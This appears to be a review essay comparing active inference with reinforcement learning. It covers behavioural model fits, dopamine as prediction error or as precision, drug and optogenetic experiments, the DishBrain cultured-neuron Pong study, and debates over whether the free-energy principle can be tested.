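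These results drew the most criticism in the reviews published by the journal eLife. At 250 measurements per second, a two-second recording from one region gives 500 chances to find a correlation. With no real effect, about 25 would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The revised preprint, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, did not correct for these multiple comparisons, on the grounds that correlations lasting so long would be almost impossible by chance. One reviewer replied that this argument "does not make sense".

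The set of significant regions changed when the researchers then applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives. Zhang and colleagues told the reviewers that their EEG results were "somewhat unstable" and suggested that the cause might be noise or their use of an average head model instead of one for each person. Another reviewer advised caution about the locations because the regions also changed with the method used to estimate them. The editors' assessment rose from "useful but incomplete" for the 2024 preprint to "valuable" and "solid" for the final paper.

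Even a stable map would not favour active inference over reward learning, because the researchers never tested whether the quantities in the reinforcement learning models matched the EEG just as well. Expected reward, which both theories contain, also correlated with activity in the middle frontal gyrus when people chose a path.

### Psychiatric patients and slot machines

The largest of these comparisons is by Hakimi, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders*. They studied 242 people with depression (most of whom also had an anxiety disorder), 147 with substance use disorders and 54 healthy people. Everyone played 20 rounds of a game with three options, and each round lasted 16 trials. Each option had an unknown probability of winning, which stayed fixed within a round and changed between rounds.

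Hakimi and colleagues compared seven reinforcement learning models with eight active inference models. One of the active inference models had a protected exceedance probability of 1, so it was almost certainly the best model for more participants than any other. It predicted 67% of choices correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

The winning model has five parameters: how random a person's choices are at first, how fast they learn from wins, how fast they learn from losses, how quickly they forget, and how pessimistic they are about options they haven't tried. Both patient groups forgot faster than the healthy group. People with depression learned faster from losses than people with substance use disorders and were more pessimistic, which made them less inclined to explore. Simple measures such as the number of wins did not differ between the groups, although these fitted parameters did.

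The reinforcement learning models differed in features such as sensitivity to reward and separate learning rates for wins and losses. The researchers do not mention an information bonus in their main description of these models. The winning model has no parameter for how much a person wants to win, or why.

### The two-step task

Researchers designed the two-step task to separate habit from planning. In the first step, a person chooses between two actions. One leads to state B with probability 0.7 and to state C with probability 0.3, and the other does the reverse. In the second step, the person chooses between two options there, and the chosen option may or may not give a reward. The chances of a reward drift over time, so it's worth checking neglected options. If a rare move to state C leads to a reward, a person acting from habit repeats the same first-step action, while a person who plans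 switches to the action that usually leads to C.

The standard model of the two-step task is a hybrid reinforcement learner that mixes habit with planning. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, compared it with four active inference variants on four public datasets. Active inference fit clearly better on two small datasets, with 24 and 21 participants, by both AIC and BIC. On the other two, with 197 and 36 participants, the hybrid was slightly ahead or tied by AIC, while active inference was ahead by BIC.

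About half of all participants showed some sensitivity to information gain, but this explains only part of active inference's advantage. On the two datasets where active inference won, its lead was largest for the people who planned the most, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.63, and was only loosely related to how strongly a person valued information. The models also differ in how they learn. The active inference models track how uncertain each estimate is, and most of them include gradual forgetting about options the person hasn't tried lately. The variant without forgetting did badly on every dataset. The hybrid also lacks forgetting, so adding it might close some of the gap.

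Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, extended both kinds of model to predict reaction times by adding a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence for two options builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, so decisions between similar options take longer. They used the 24-person dataset, one of the two that active inference had clearly fitted better, and excluded one person who had missed or rushed 44% of the trials. Active inference described an estimated 90% of the remaining 23 people better by BIC, and 92% by AIC. The result shows that the advantage holds under a different method, but it is not an independent replication because Gijsen and colleagues had analysed the same people.

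Among the active inference variants, AIC favoured the full version, which combines all the learning mechanisms, while BIC favoured two simpler ones. In the recovery test, the scoring often misclassified data from the full version as coming from a simpler one. The models predicted reaction times well in the second step but not in the first, where people answered about equally fast whether the options were close or far apart. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues suspect that people had already decided during the pause of more than three seconds between trials.

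### The missing rival

Neither Zhang's two reinforcement learners nor the hybrid in the two-step studies had an information bonus, though such bonuses have been standard in reinforcement learning since the 1990s. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) cites the upper confidence bound algorithm, which raises the score of options that are uncertain or that the agent hasn't tried for a long time.

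A reviewer of Zhang's first version wrote, "I don't see how this is strong evidence for active inference per se". In response, the researchers added the model-based learner, which still had no bonus. They conceded in their reply that one could design a better reinforcement learning model with a similar exploration strategy.

In the two-step task, such a model would match active inference exactly if it also shared its learning rule. Gijsen and colleagues define the log preference for a reward as λ and for no reward as −λ, apart from a shared constant. If an option pays with probability p, its pragmatic value is

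pλ − (1 − p)λ = 2λp − λ

The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent ranks options by 2λp plus the expected information gain. A reinforcement learner that gets a reward of 2λ for each win, plus the same information gain as a bonus, ranks them identically. The two models give every choice the same probability, so an experiment couldn't distinguish them however many participants it had.

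The parameter λ, which the theory presents as the strength of a person's preference, acts as an exchange rate between money and information. When λ is 0, the agent cares only about information, and as λ grows, the agent cares more about money. Fitting λ to a person's choices measures how that person trades one for the other.

The snack study is an exception, because rewards for single snacks cannot reproduce the variety that KL control predicts. But its evidence is about how people combine their preferences, and a reward-learning model with a bonus for variety would predict the same choices.

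### What choices can reveal about values

In all these experiments, people already had preferences among the outcomes before the first trial. They liked some snacks more than others, and they preferred money to no money. During the experiment they learned which options led to these outcomes. This learning doesn't change how much people value the outcomes, and both theories allow for it.

In one of Gijsen's datasets, participants made choices to spare themselves electric shocks in one condition and to spare an anonymous stranger in the other. The models represent both preferences in the same way, with a number for how much better "no shock" is than "shock". They take the preferences for granted, and neither theory explains here why anyone would care about the stranger. Schwartenbeck and colleagues likewise say that how people acquire their preferences "remains a key question".

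An experiment on the origin of values would have to create a new preference and watch it form. Experimenters could start with colours that people neither like nor dislike, show some much more often than others, and pair a few of the rare ones with something pleasant, such as food. If people learn preferences by counting what they observe, as some simulated active inference agents do, they should come to like the frequent colours. If they learn from reward, they should come to like the colours paired with food. Schwartenbeck and colleagues asked people to rate colours before and after their second experiment, but they used the ratings to choose the colours and to check the fitted preferences. A result in favour of counting would still not show where the first preferences come from, and a liking for food presumably forms long before any experiment.

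## Neural experiments on dopamine and on cultured neurons

A reward learner with an information bonus can make the same choices as an active inference agent, so choices alone may not distinguish the two accounts. Brain activity might, because each account has its own hypothesis about dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. About nine in ten of the dopamine neurons that send fibres to other parts of the brain lie in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. Their fibres run to the striatum, which helps select actions, and to the frontal cortex, among other places.

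### Prediction error or precision

In reinforcement learning accounts, dopamine signals the reward prediction error. The evidence comes mostly from recordings of midbrain neurons in trained animals, as Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) recount in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. These neurons fire strongly for an unexpected reward, less for an expected one, and also for a cue that predicts reward. Their firing drops when an expected reward doesn't come. The signal is also supposed to teach the animal values. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* connects this with an older finding about animal learning: pairing a cue with a reward teaches the animal nothing unless the reward is unexpected.

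In active inference, dopamine sets precision, the agent's confidence in its ranking of policies, and so controls how closely choices follow that ranking. An early version of the idea, *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* (2012), dealt only with the slow background level of dopamine. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014), in *The anatomy of choice*, extended it to fast bursts, with two equations:

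P(π|s) ∝ exp[ γ Q(π|s) ]

γ = α / (1 − V)

Q(π|s), the score of policy π in state s, is minus the KL divergence between the outcomes the policy would bring and the preferred outcomes, so its maximum is zero. This version of the theory has no ambiguity term. V is the policies' average score, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each. γ is the precision, and α, which Friston and colleagues set at 8, is a constant for the agent's prior confidence. Precision is 8 when the agent is certain to get exactly what it prefers, and it falls as the agent's prospects get worse.

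Suppose a player holds a small cash offer and can wait for a large one, at the risk of losing both. The player's preferences assign probability 0.7 to the large sum, 0.25 to the small sum and 0.05 to nothing, and waiting is equally likely to lead to the large sum or to nothing. Waiting scores −0.98 and accepting scores −1.39. Solving the two equations gives a precision of 3.9, and the player waits 83% of the time. If the large offer arrives, the score rises to −0.36 and precision rises to 5.9. If the small offer disappears, every policy leads to nothing and precision drops to 2.0.

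A reward prediction error would also be positive when the large offer arrives and negative when the small one disappears. The simulated firing resembles this error even more closely, because Friston and colleagues assume that each release of dopamine raises precision and that the effect then fades. The neurons therefore have to fire in a burst to raise precision to a new level, then at a lower rate to keep it there.

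Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, accept that the two hypotheses make the same predictions for outcomes that are better or worse than expected. They look for different predictions about cues that give information but no reward, and about what dopamine does before any learning can take place. The table compares the simplest form of each hypothesis.

| Situation | Reward prediction error | Precision | Typical finding |
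|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected cue for a reward | Burst | Burst | Burst |
| Expected reward does not come | Dip | Dip | Dip |
| Cue for a sure small reward, compared with a gamble of equal average size | Equal bursts | Larger burst for the gamble | About equal |
| Cue that brings information but no reward | No response | Burst if it helps the agent choose | Response in several studies |
| Too little dopamine during training | Poor learning | Normal learning, erratic choices | Mostly erratic choices |
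| Stimulation of dopamine neurons in place of reward | The preceding action or cue gains value | The same, through a false belief that a reward came | It often gains value |

The model predicts lower precision for the sure reward than for the gamble, although confidence might be expected to be highest when the outcome is certain. This is because the precision equation measures how good the agent's prospects are, and in this version a spread of outcomes counts as good. For an animal whose preferred probability doubles with each extra drop of juice, from none to one to two, a cue for one certain drop gives a precision of 3.6, and a cue for an even chance of two drops or none gives 5.1. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, reports that dopamine neurons respond alike to cues that differ in the size and probability of a reward, as long as the average reward is the same.

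This slightly favours the prediction error. The gap between 3.6 and 5.1 narrows when the animal's preferences are sharper. According to the review, the recordings are also too noisy to show whether the neurons follow the physical amount of reward or its subjective worth. The 2017 version of expected free energy would also score the two cues equally if the animal treats the gamble as pure chance.

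### The limited-offer game

The example of the two cash offers comes from Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*. They scanned 24 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Each game lasted four or eight rounds and began with an offer of either 9 to 15 pence or 29 to 35 pence. In each round the player could accept the offer or wait, and if they waited, it could stay, vanish or turn into 80 pence. As the game went on, the 80 pence became less likely and losing the offer became more likely. The players had practised for an hour, so they had little left to learn.

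In the long games, players accepted the larger opening offers after 3.0 rounds on average and the smaller ones after 5.2. The active inference model explained 81% of the variance in their choices, compared with 78% for a model that maximized expected utility alone, and was more accurate for 21 of the 24 players. As in the snack experiment, the models differed only in that the active inference model included a preference for varied outcomes.

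The researchers then used each player's fitted model to estimate precision in every round and looked for midbrain activity that rose and fell with it. They found such activity in both dopamine regions, with corrected p-values between 0.005 and 0.008. When they added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, neither explained a significant amount of midbrain activity. Precision remained significant in the ventral tegmental area (p = 0.035 and 0.039) but narrowly missed significance in the substantia nigra (p = 0.070).

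This result is the best direct support for the precision hypothesis, but it has weaknesses. Midbrain activity followed the level of precision, while changes in precision had no significant effect. Yet precision resembles recorded dopamine firing mostly in its changes, the bursts and dips. Also, precision in this model is just expected value put through the formula 8/(1 − V), with a different prior confidence for each person and a bonus for varied outcomes, so comparing precision with expected value means comparing two closely related curves.

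The third weakness is that the analysis did not include a reward prediction error. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue that none was needed, because prediction errors are part of learning and the players already knew the odds. But someone who knows the odds can still compute a prediction error. When 10 pence turns into 80, the value of the player's position rises, and the temporal-difference error equals that increase. Other researchers have recorded such signals in tasks where the experimenters told people the odds.

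The theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, which the experiment did not test. In the companion paper *The anatomy of choice: active inference and agency* (2013), a simulated player loses the offer and must sit out the remaining rounds. Simulated dopamine firing falls sharply, but small bursts then follow each new cue and grow towards the end, although the player can no longer affect the outcome. A prediction error would be zero in those rounds, because the value stays at zero. The real players also sat through such rounds in the scanner, but the researchers assumed that the players had stopped deciding and set precision to zero for those rounds.

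### Learning without dopamine, and dopamine without reward

In many experiments, animals with very little dopamine learned but performed badly, and they performed well once the researchers restored their dopamine. If dopamine teaches values, these animals should not have learned. FitzGerald and co-workers tried to explain this, along with two other findings, in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (2015). Their simulated agent sees one of two cues, makes one of two responses and then wins or doesn't. It learns the odds by counting outcomes, and precision plays no direct part in the counting.

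One simulation imitated dopamine loss by fixing the agent's precision at a very low value for 32 trials. The agent chose almost at random and seemed to have learned nothing. When precision could vary normally again, the agent's choices improved at once, because it had kept counting outcomes during those trials.

Defenders of the prediction-error account reply that the brain has two learning systems. One uses dopamine to build habits, and the other learns an explicit model of the task without it. FitzGerald and co-workers answer that the second system should then be able to guide behaviour when dopamine is low, yet performance suffers badly. Similarly, Friston and Parr point out that in Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, medication speeds up patients' movements before they could have learned anything from it. This is strong evidence that dopamine affects action directly,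 but it does not rule out that dopamine also drives learning.

The precision hypothesis has a harder time with optogenetic experiments, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then activate them with a flash. Animals come to prefer places and actions that are followed by a flash to their dopamine neurons, even without any reward. This is easy to explain if dopamine is a teaching signal. FitzGerald argues instead that the flash gives the animal a false belief. In this version of active inference, the agent is biased towards believing that it is in a valuable state, and higher precision strengthens the bias. When the flash forces precision up, the agent can explain its own confidence only by concluding that it has been rewarded.

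Suppose the agent's evidence favours "no win" by 1,000 to 1, and a win scores 0.5 more than no win. The agent's bias multiplies the odds of a win by exp(0.5γ), where γ is precision. At a precision of 8, the odds still favour "no win" by 18 to 1, but at 16 they favour a win by 3 to 1. When FitzGerald and co-workers fixed precision at 16 after one response, the simulated agent came to prefer that response, which never won, over another that won half the time.

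This explanation doesn't work for the newer versions of active inference in which preferences only rank plans and don't bias perception. Experimenters could also test the explanation by making the absence of reward more obvious. If the evidence were a million to one against a win, the same bias would fail and the simulated agent would learn nothing from the flash, whereas a teaching signal would work as well as before.

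Three experiments with rats already cast some doubt on the idea that activating dopamine neurons makes an animal falsely believe it has been rewarded. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated these neurons while rats learned which events follow which, with and without reward. The cues before the activation gained no value, although both the false-belief explanation and the simplest prediction-error account predict that they would. Instead, the rats linked the cues to the particular events that came afterwards, whether or not those events were rewarding. The results suggest that the dopamine signal helps animals learn the structure of their world.

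FitzGerald's simulated dopamine responses also moved straight from the reward to the cue as the agent learned. In simple temporal-difference models, the response moves back gradually instead. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* cites rat recordings in which the response appeared at the start of the cue without this gradual shift. But FitzGerald and co-workers acknowledge that a temporal-difference learner can produce the same direct shift if it keeps a short-lived record of recent events, called an eligibility trace. They also acknowledge that their model does not explain why dopamine affects how much effort an animal will make for a reward.

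### Information without reward

An event can be surprising without being informative. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016), in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, designed an fMRI experiment to separate the two. On each trial, 27 people saw a shape and heard a tone, then won or lost 10 to 30 pence. They knew which shapes and tones were good and which were bad, and that a good one led to a win 90% of the time. But only the shape or only the tone predicted the outcome at any given time, and this switched five or six times in a session of 60 trials. After each outcome, people rated how sure they were about which one currently mattered, and these ratings didn't affect their earnings.

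Suppose someone thinks that shapes and tones are equally likely to count. If both are bad and a win follows, the win had a probability of only 0.1, so its surprise is 2.30. But the person learns nothing about which one counts, because a win was equally unlikely either way. If the shape is good, the tone is bad and a win follows, the win's surprise is only 0.69, but the person can now be 90% sure that shapes count. The KL divergence between the old belief and the new one is 0.37.

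Midbrain activity varied with the size of these belief shifts, even when the analysis included the money and the reward prediction error. Surprise alone was associated with activity in frontal regions. People who tracked the rule better showed weaker midbrain effects (correlation −0.44), which the researchers had not expected from the theory.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the midbrain responds only to reward. Its support for the precision hypothesis is less direct, because the participants made no choice that could win them more money, so a cue about which rule applied could not increase their confidence in any policy. The midbrain seems to have followed something closer to epistemic value.

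*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports a similar result from measurements of dopamine itself, released in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Six rats learned that one neutral cue follows another, A before B and C before D, without rewards. By the third trial of a session, B and D caused little dopamine release. When the researchers then swapped them, so that D followed A and B followed C, the response returned. Neither hypothesis in its simple form predicts this, because the swap changed neither the rats' prospects of reward nor what they should do. A general prediction error, for any event the animal has learned to expect, would explain it.

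Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, found that animals learn according to how much information a cue gives them about when a reward will come, and that the dopamine response to the cue reflects this. The finding challenges theories in which learning depends on pairing alone. But a cue that signals when food is coming also changes its expected value at that moment, so the result doesn't clearly favour precision over prediction error.

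### What drugs change

If dopamine sets precision, a drug that acts on dopamine should change it. Iglesias, Kasper and colleagues (2021), in *Cholinergic and dopaminergic effects on prediction error and uncertainty responses*, ran two drug studies with fMRI. Participants, all men, heard a high or low tone and predicted whether a picture of a face or a house would follow. The link between tone and picture changed over time, and participants received no rewards for correct predictions. An earlier study by the same group had found midbrain activity that tracked the precision-weighted prediction error about the picture. The new studies tested whether this activity came from dopamine.

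| Study | Drug acting on dopamine | Drug acting on acetylcholine | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amisulpride (blocks receptors) | Biperiden (blocks receptors) | 75 |
| 2 | Levodopa (raises dopamine) | Galantamine (raises acetylcholine) | 69 |

Each study also had a placebo group. Midbrain activity, averaged over all groups, again followed the precision-weighted errors. But the drugs did not alter this activity in the way the researchers had predicted, and they did not affect people's predictions. Differences between the groups appeared only when the researchers separated the errors from their precision. Some of these differences fitted the hypothesis poorly. For example, galantamine, which acts on acetylcholine, increased the midbrain's response to errors about the picture.

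Iglesias and colleagues list reasons to be cautious about this negative result. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors can increase dopamine release at low doses, because some of those receptors inhibit the neurons that carry them. The studies also concerned the precision of beliefs about pictures, whereas Friston and co-workers link dopamine to the precision of policies, so a null result on pictures is little evidence against their hypothesis.

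Adams, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, examined policy precision more directly. They used positron emission tomography, a scanning method that uses a radioactive tracer, to estimate the availability of dopamine 2/3 receptors in people's brains. They then fitted reinforcement learning and active inference models to the same people's choices. Receptor availability in the striatum correlated with how consistently people chose. More consistent choices corresponded to a lower decision temperature in the reinforcement learning model and a higher policy precision in the active inference model.

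Precision is the inverse of temperature, so the two parameters play the same role, and the result links dopamine receptors to consistent choice without favouring either theory. The theories differ over whether precision is a fixed trait or something the agent recalculates at every moment, but a single scan of each person's receptors can't show which view is correct.

Other drug studies fit the idea that dopamine affects how people decide. *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs* (2023) found that sulpiride, another receptor blocker, made people's investments in a trust game more variable. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* (2023) linked dopamine to how much evidence people gather before choosing, but found no effect of its drugs on activity in the striatum. In *D2/D3 dopamine supports the precision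 of mental state inferences* (2024), haloperidol, which blocks the same receptors, made people less inclined to see harmful intent in a partner who divided money unfairly. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, did not have the opposite effect, though one would expect it to if dopamine simply turned precision up and down.

### Newer tests of the prediction-error account

Campbell and colleagues tested in mice whether the circuit between dopamine neurons and the striatum can carry out temporal-difference learning by itself. The mice smelled one of two odours, and after one of them, on 75% of trials, the researchers used light to activate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. They gave no actual reward. Over training, the mice developed a dopamine response to that odour and a dip when the light didn't come, and their response to the expected light shrank.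 These changes appeared in the five mice with light-sensitive fibres but not in the three control mice. The mice also made more anticipatory facial movements after the odour paired with the light.

The changes were small, with responses to the odour and to the missing light about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. The experiment also traced them to the nucleus accumbens, where the odour gradually came to excite D1 neurons, named after the dopamine receptor they carry. The activity of these neurons behaved like an estimate of value.

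To bypass learning, the researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when D1 activity started suddenly, fell below its normal level when the activity stopped, and settled slightly below normal while it was steady. A temporal-difference error behaves this way when the animal discounts future rewards, and a model with discounting predicted new data better than one that tracked only changes. The best-fitting discount factor was 0.53 per second. An earlier estimate from behaving mice was 0.56, although another laboratory had found about 0.9.

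The experiment is a problem for the precision hypothesis, at least as FitzGerald and co-workers stated it. In their model, dopamine influences learning only by changing the activity of the neurons it reaches. Campbell and colleagues saw no direct response of D1 neurons to dopamine release, yet the neurons' responses to the odour grew stronger over training. Dopamine could have changed activity elsewhere in the brain, but a teaching signal is the simpler explanation. The model also predicts that dopamine can't strengthen connections onto neurons that are inactive at the time. The result doesn't contradict that prediction, because the odour was there to activate the neurons.

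Not every recent test favours the prediction error. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that the dopamine response to a cue emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward failed to come, but the dip for a missing reward took about 107. In the standard temporal-difference model, the dip should appear with the cue response or before it. The researchers prefer a different theory, in which animals learn what a missing reward means only after they firmly link the cue to the reward. They concede that a temporal-difference model that learns the timing of rewards later could also fit the results.

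In an older study of mice, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response to expected rewards shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue needed weeks of training. Both findings also fit poorly with FitzGerald's model. In that model, the same learned odds cause the cue to raise precision and a missing reward to lower it, so the two responses should grow at the same rate. These recent animal studies compared prediction errors with alternatives other than precision. Testing prediction errors directly against precision in recordings of dopamine neurons would require the precision model's predictions for the same trials.

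### Could one signal do both jobs?

The two hypotheses partly concern different effects of dopamine. In reward learning, a burst changes the connections between neurons, which determines later choices, while in active inference the level of dopamine affects the choice the animal is making now. The equations allow dopamine to do both. When no reward arrives and the future is not discounted, the temporal-difference error equals the change in value. Under the precision equation, a change in value also changes 1/γ, by the same amount divided by −α. If bursts signal changes and their effects build up and fade, the accumulated level can act as precision, which is how Friston and colleagues simulated their dopamine neurons.

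Some reinforcement learning models already allow dopamine to affect choice. In these models, the striatum holds separate "go" and "no go" weights for each action, and extra dopamine at the moment of choice increases the contrast between them. FitzGerald and co-workers in turn accept that dopamine may also affect learning directly. Friston and Parr allow for several roles, depending on the dopamine pathway.

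Parkinson's medication and experiments on dopamine loss show dopamine's immediate effect on action, and Campbell's mice show its effect on learning. If dopamine has both effects in the brain, that would weaken the claim of FitzGerald and co-workers that there is little need for a separate temporal-difference learner. But it would also mean that finding a dopamine neuron that fires like a prediction error is not enough evidence that the brain stores its goals as learned values. In either case, the experiment does not explain the first preferences. A thirsty mouse wants water before any training, and the researchers used a drop of water to calibrate their light.

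### Neurons that played Pong

Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, applied the free-energy principle to cultured brain cells. They grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on electrode-covered chips, with about a million cells per chip. Their system, DishBrain, connected the chip to a simulated game like Pong. Electrodes in one area signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity in another area moved the paddle.

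The cells came from the cortex, so they had no midbrain to supply them with dopamine, and the researchers gave them no food or other ordinary reward. The cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The researchers reasoned from the free-energy principle that if neurons act to keep their input predictable, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random stimulation, and so play better.

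The cultures showed apparent learning within five minutes of play, and control conditions did not. The improvement depended on the feedback after hits and misses, since it disappeared when silence replaced that feedback. The silent condition is useful for the theory because a culture that receives no signal after a miss has no unpredictable input to escape. The effect was not uniform, however. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* (2026) reanalysed 24 cultures over 262 sessions of play and 175 of rest, looking for activity that separates successful from unsuccessful learning.

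The criticism in print centred on the language. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, published in the same journal in 2023, Balci and colleagues objected that the experiment did not justify the words "intelligence" or "sentience". Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience narrowly, as responsiveness to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. That definition does not require any experience, but most readers will take the word to mean more. *Playing Brains*, a 2023 paper on the ethics of the system, describes it more plainly as a closed loop in which cells respond to stimulation and their responses change the stimulation they receive.

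The regular burst and the random stimulation differed in length as well as predictability, so the cells may have responded to the length of the disturbance rather than its randomness. If random stimulation breaks up the pattern of activity that led to it, and a regular burst leaves the pattern alone, patterns that hit the ball will survive. This process could produce the improvement without a generative model or any expectation about the ball. A fairer test would use feedback of equal length and strength that differs only in predictability.

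A reinforcement learner could also do what the cultures did if its designer penalised each miss. The experiment shows learning without a conventional reward or a dopamine system, but the researchers still chose different feedback for hits and misses. A modeller using the discrete-time version of active inference would have to make a similar choice by giving the agent a preference for regular bursts over random stimulation. Without any preference among observations, the agent would have no reason to favour either if it learned nothing from them.

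A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compared the same kind of cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which trains artificial neural networks by reward. It used both mouse and human cells to check that the learning did not depend on one source. Such a comparison can show which system needs less experience to play well, but not whether the cells prefer predictable input or merely respond to a signal that works like a penalty, because either would make them better at Pong.

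## Whether the theory can be tested

Kagan and colleagues used the free-energy principle to predict that cultured neurons would change their activity to avoid random stimulation, and the cultures did get better at Pong. If the cultures had not improved, defenders could have kept the principle by arguing that the cells had come to expect random stimulation or needed more time. This is why critics call active inference unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could conflict with it.

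The claim that active inference cannot be tested combines three complaints. The first is that the free-energy principle is a theorem, so observations cannot contradict it. The second is that a modeller can choose an agent's prior preferences after seeing what the agent does, and so fit any behaviour. The third is that researchers have seldom tested specific models in ways that could have shown them to be wrong. Many defenders accept the complaint about the principle but reject the one about the models, so the three should be considered separately.

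### A principle that cannot be false

Friston does not dispute that the principle is a tautology. Colombo and Wright (2018) point out in *First principles in the life sciences* that the 2012 dialogue on the dark room calls the tautology "deliberate" and compares it with natural selection, where an organism is here because it is fit and is fit because it is here. In the same way, a mammal that keeps its temperature near 37 °C necessarily avoids surprising temperatures. No thermometer reading could conflict with this, because the readings determine which temperatures count as surprising.

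Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept that they are formalizing a truism, that systems on average do what they do on average. They think the formal version is worth having, and they relate it to the principle of least action in physics. To predict the flight of an iron ball, a physicist uses a formula called the Lagrangian, here the ball's kinetic energy minus its gravitational potential energy. The ball takes the path on which the total of this quantity over time, the action, is smallest (strictly, stationary). The principle does not supply the Lagrangian, so if the ball lands in the wrong place, the physicist corrects the Lagrangian, perhaps by adding the pull of a nearby magnet, and keeps the principle. The generative model plays the same role in the free-energy principle as the Lagrangian does here.

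A principle that nothing can refute can still be judged by how briefly it lets us describe what we observe. Any finite table of a planet's positions lies on some polynomial curve, so no table could refute the claim that planets follow polynomials. The claim is useless to astronomers because each new observation may need another term, and the formula ends up as long as the table. The principle of least action does far better because short Lagrangians built from a few standard pieces describe many kinds of motion. By this standard, the free-energy principle does well if short generative models describe many creatures, and badly if each creature and each task needs a long new model.

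In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes asks whether the principle is useful, given that it is a tautology. Noether's theorem, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also a tautology, but physicists need it. Anyone who tries to prove from scratch that a molecule floating alone in space keeps its angular momentum ends up more or less proving the theorem along the way. Mathematical trivia is just as true, but nobody runs into it while working on something else. Byrnes counts the free-energy principle as trivia because every concrete claim about the brain he has come across was easier to state without it. For example, the idea that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors is older and simpler than the principle.

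Byrnes also asks what a heating system will do if the thermostat's spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts. These questions are easy to answer if one thinks of the system as a feedback controller, and much harder if one thinks of it as predicting a constant room temperature. But a thermostat is the most favourable case for Byrnes, since control theory already explains it completely. The principle would have a better chance of proving useful for something like a whole brain, which has no such complete explanation. The test there would be whether it led researchers to a finding they could hardly have reached without it.

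Observation does bear on the principle in one way, because a real system may fail to meet the theorem's conditions. One assumption de Vries lists is that the long-run probabilities of the system's states stay constant. Animals age and die, so this is never exactly true of them, and it is far from true of a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly. Colombo and Wright describe a deeper objection from biologists who study whole organisms. These biologists doubt that anyone can list an evolving organism's possible states in advance, and without a list there is nothing to assign probabilities to.

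In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston answers a related worry, that the theory idealizes the brain, by comparing it to an astronomer's description of the Moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. He argues that this description is exact at that scale, although anyone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters, and that the activity of whole populations of neurons can likewise be described exactly as inference. But astronomers can compare the predicted orbit with the real one, so they know how little the craters affect it. A similar check on the free-energy principle would show how far its conclusions go wrong when a system only roughly meets its conditions.

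### Asking whether the principle is true

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that asking whether the free energy principle is true is a category mistake. Andrews compares the principle with equations that Alfred Lotka published in 1910 to describe chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra applied the same equations to predators and prey to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. The equations alone are neither true nor false. They became a claim about the Adriatic that could have been wrong when Volterra let the variables stand for numbers of fish.

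Andrews therefore wants to reserve the name "free energy principle" for the mathematics, which has no empirical content and doesn't need any, and to call anything that applies the mathematics to a real system an "FEP model". This distinction explains how theorists have drawn opposite conclusions from one principle, since the conclusions come from the interpretations they add to it. Some use the principle to argue that the brain represents the world and others that it does not, and there are both dualist and materialist versions.

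Colombo and Wright had considered this reading and rejected it, because Friston presents the principle as the conclusion of an argument about what any living thing must do to survive, and a formula without content cannot be such a conclusion. They trace much of the argument's force to definitions. Defining adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps surprise low protects the principle from counterexamples, but the definition fits some cases badly. They repeat Gershman and Daw's question of whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in. Dry land was very surprising for it, yet its descendants did well there. A defender can answer that exploring lowers surprise in the long run, but then almost any successful behaviour will count as lowering surprise.

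Colombo and Wright's position on the free energy principle is closer to Andrews's than it looks. Colombo and Wright quote Klein's remark that "whatever tautologies do, they don't explain why things happen". Andrews quotes the philosopher Daniel Williams, who wrote in 2020 that the principle "does not advance a causal hypothesis" about how living things keep themselves going, and agrees with him if "the principle" means only the mathematics.

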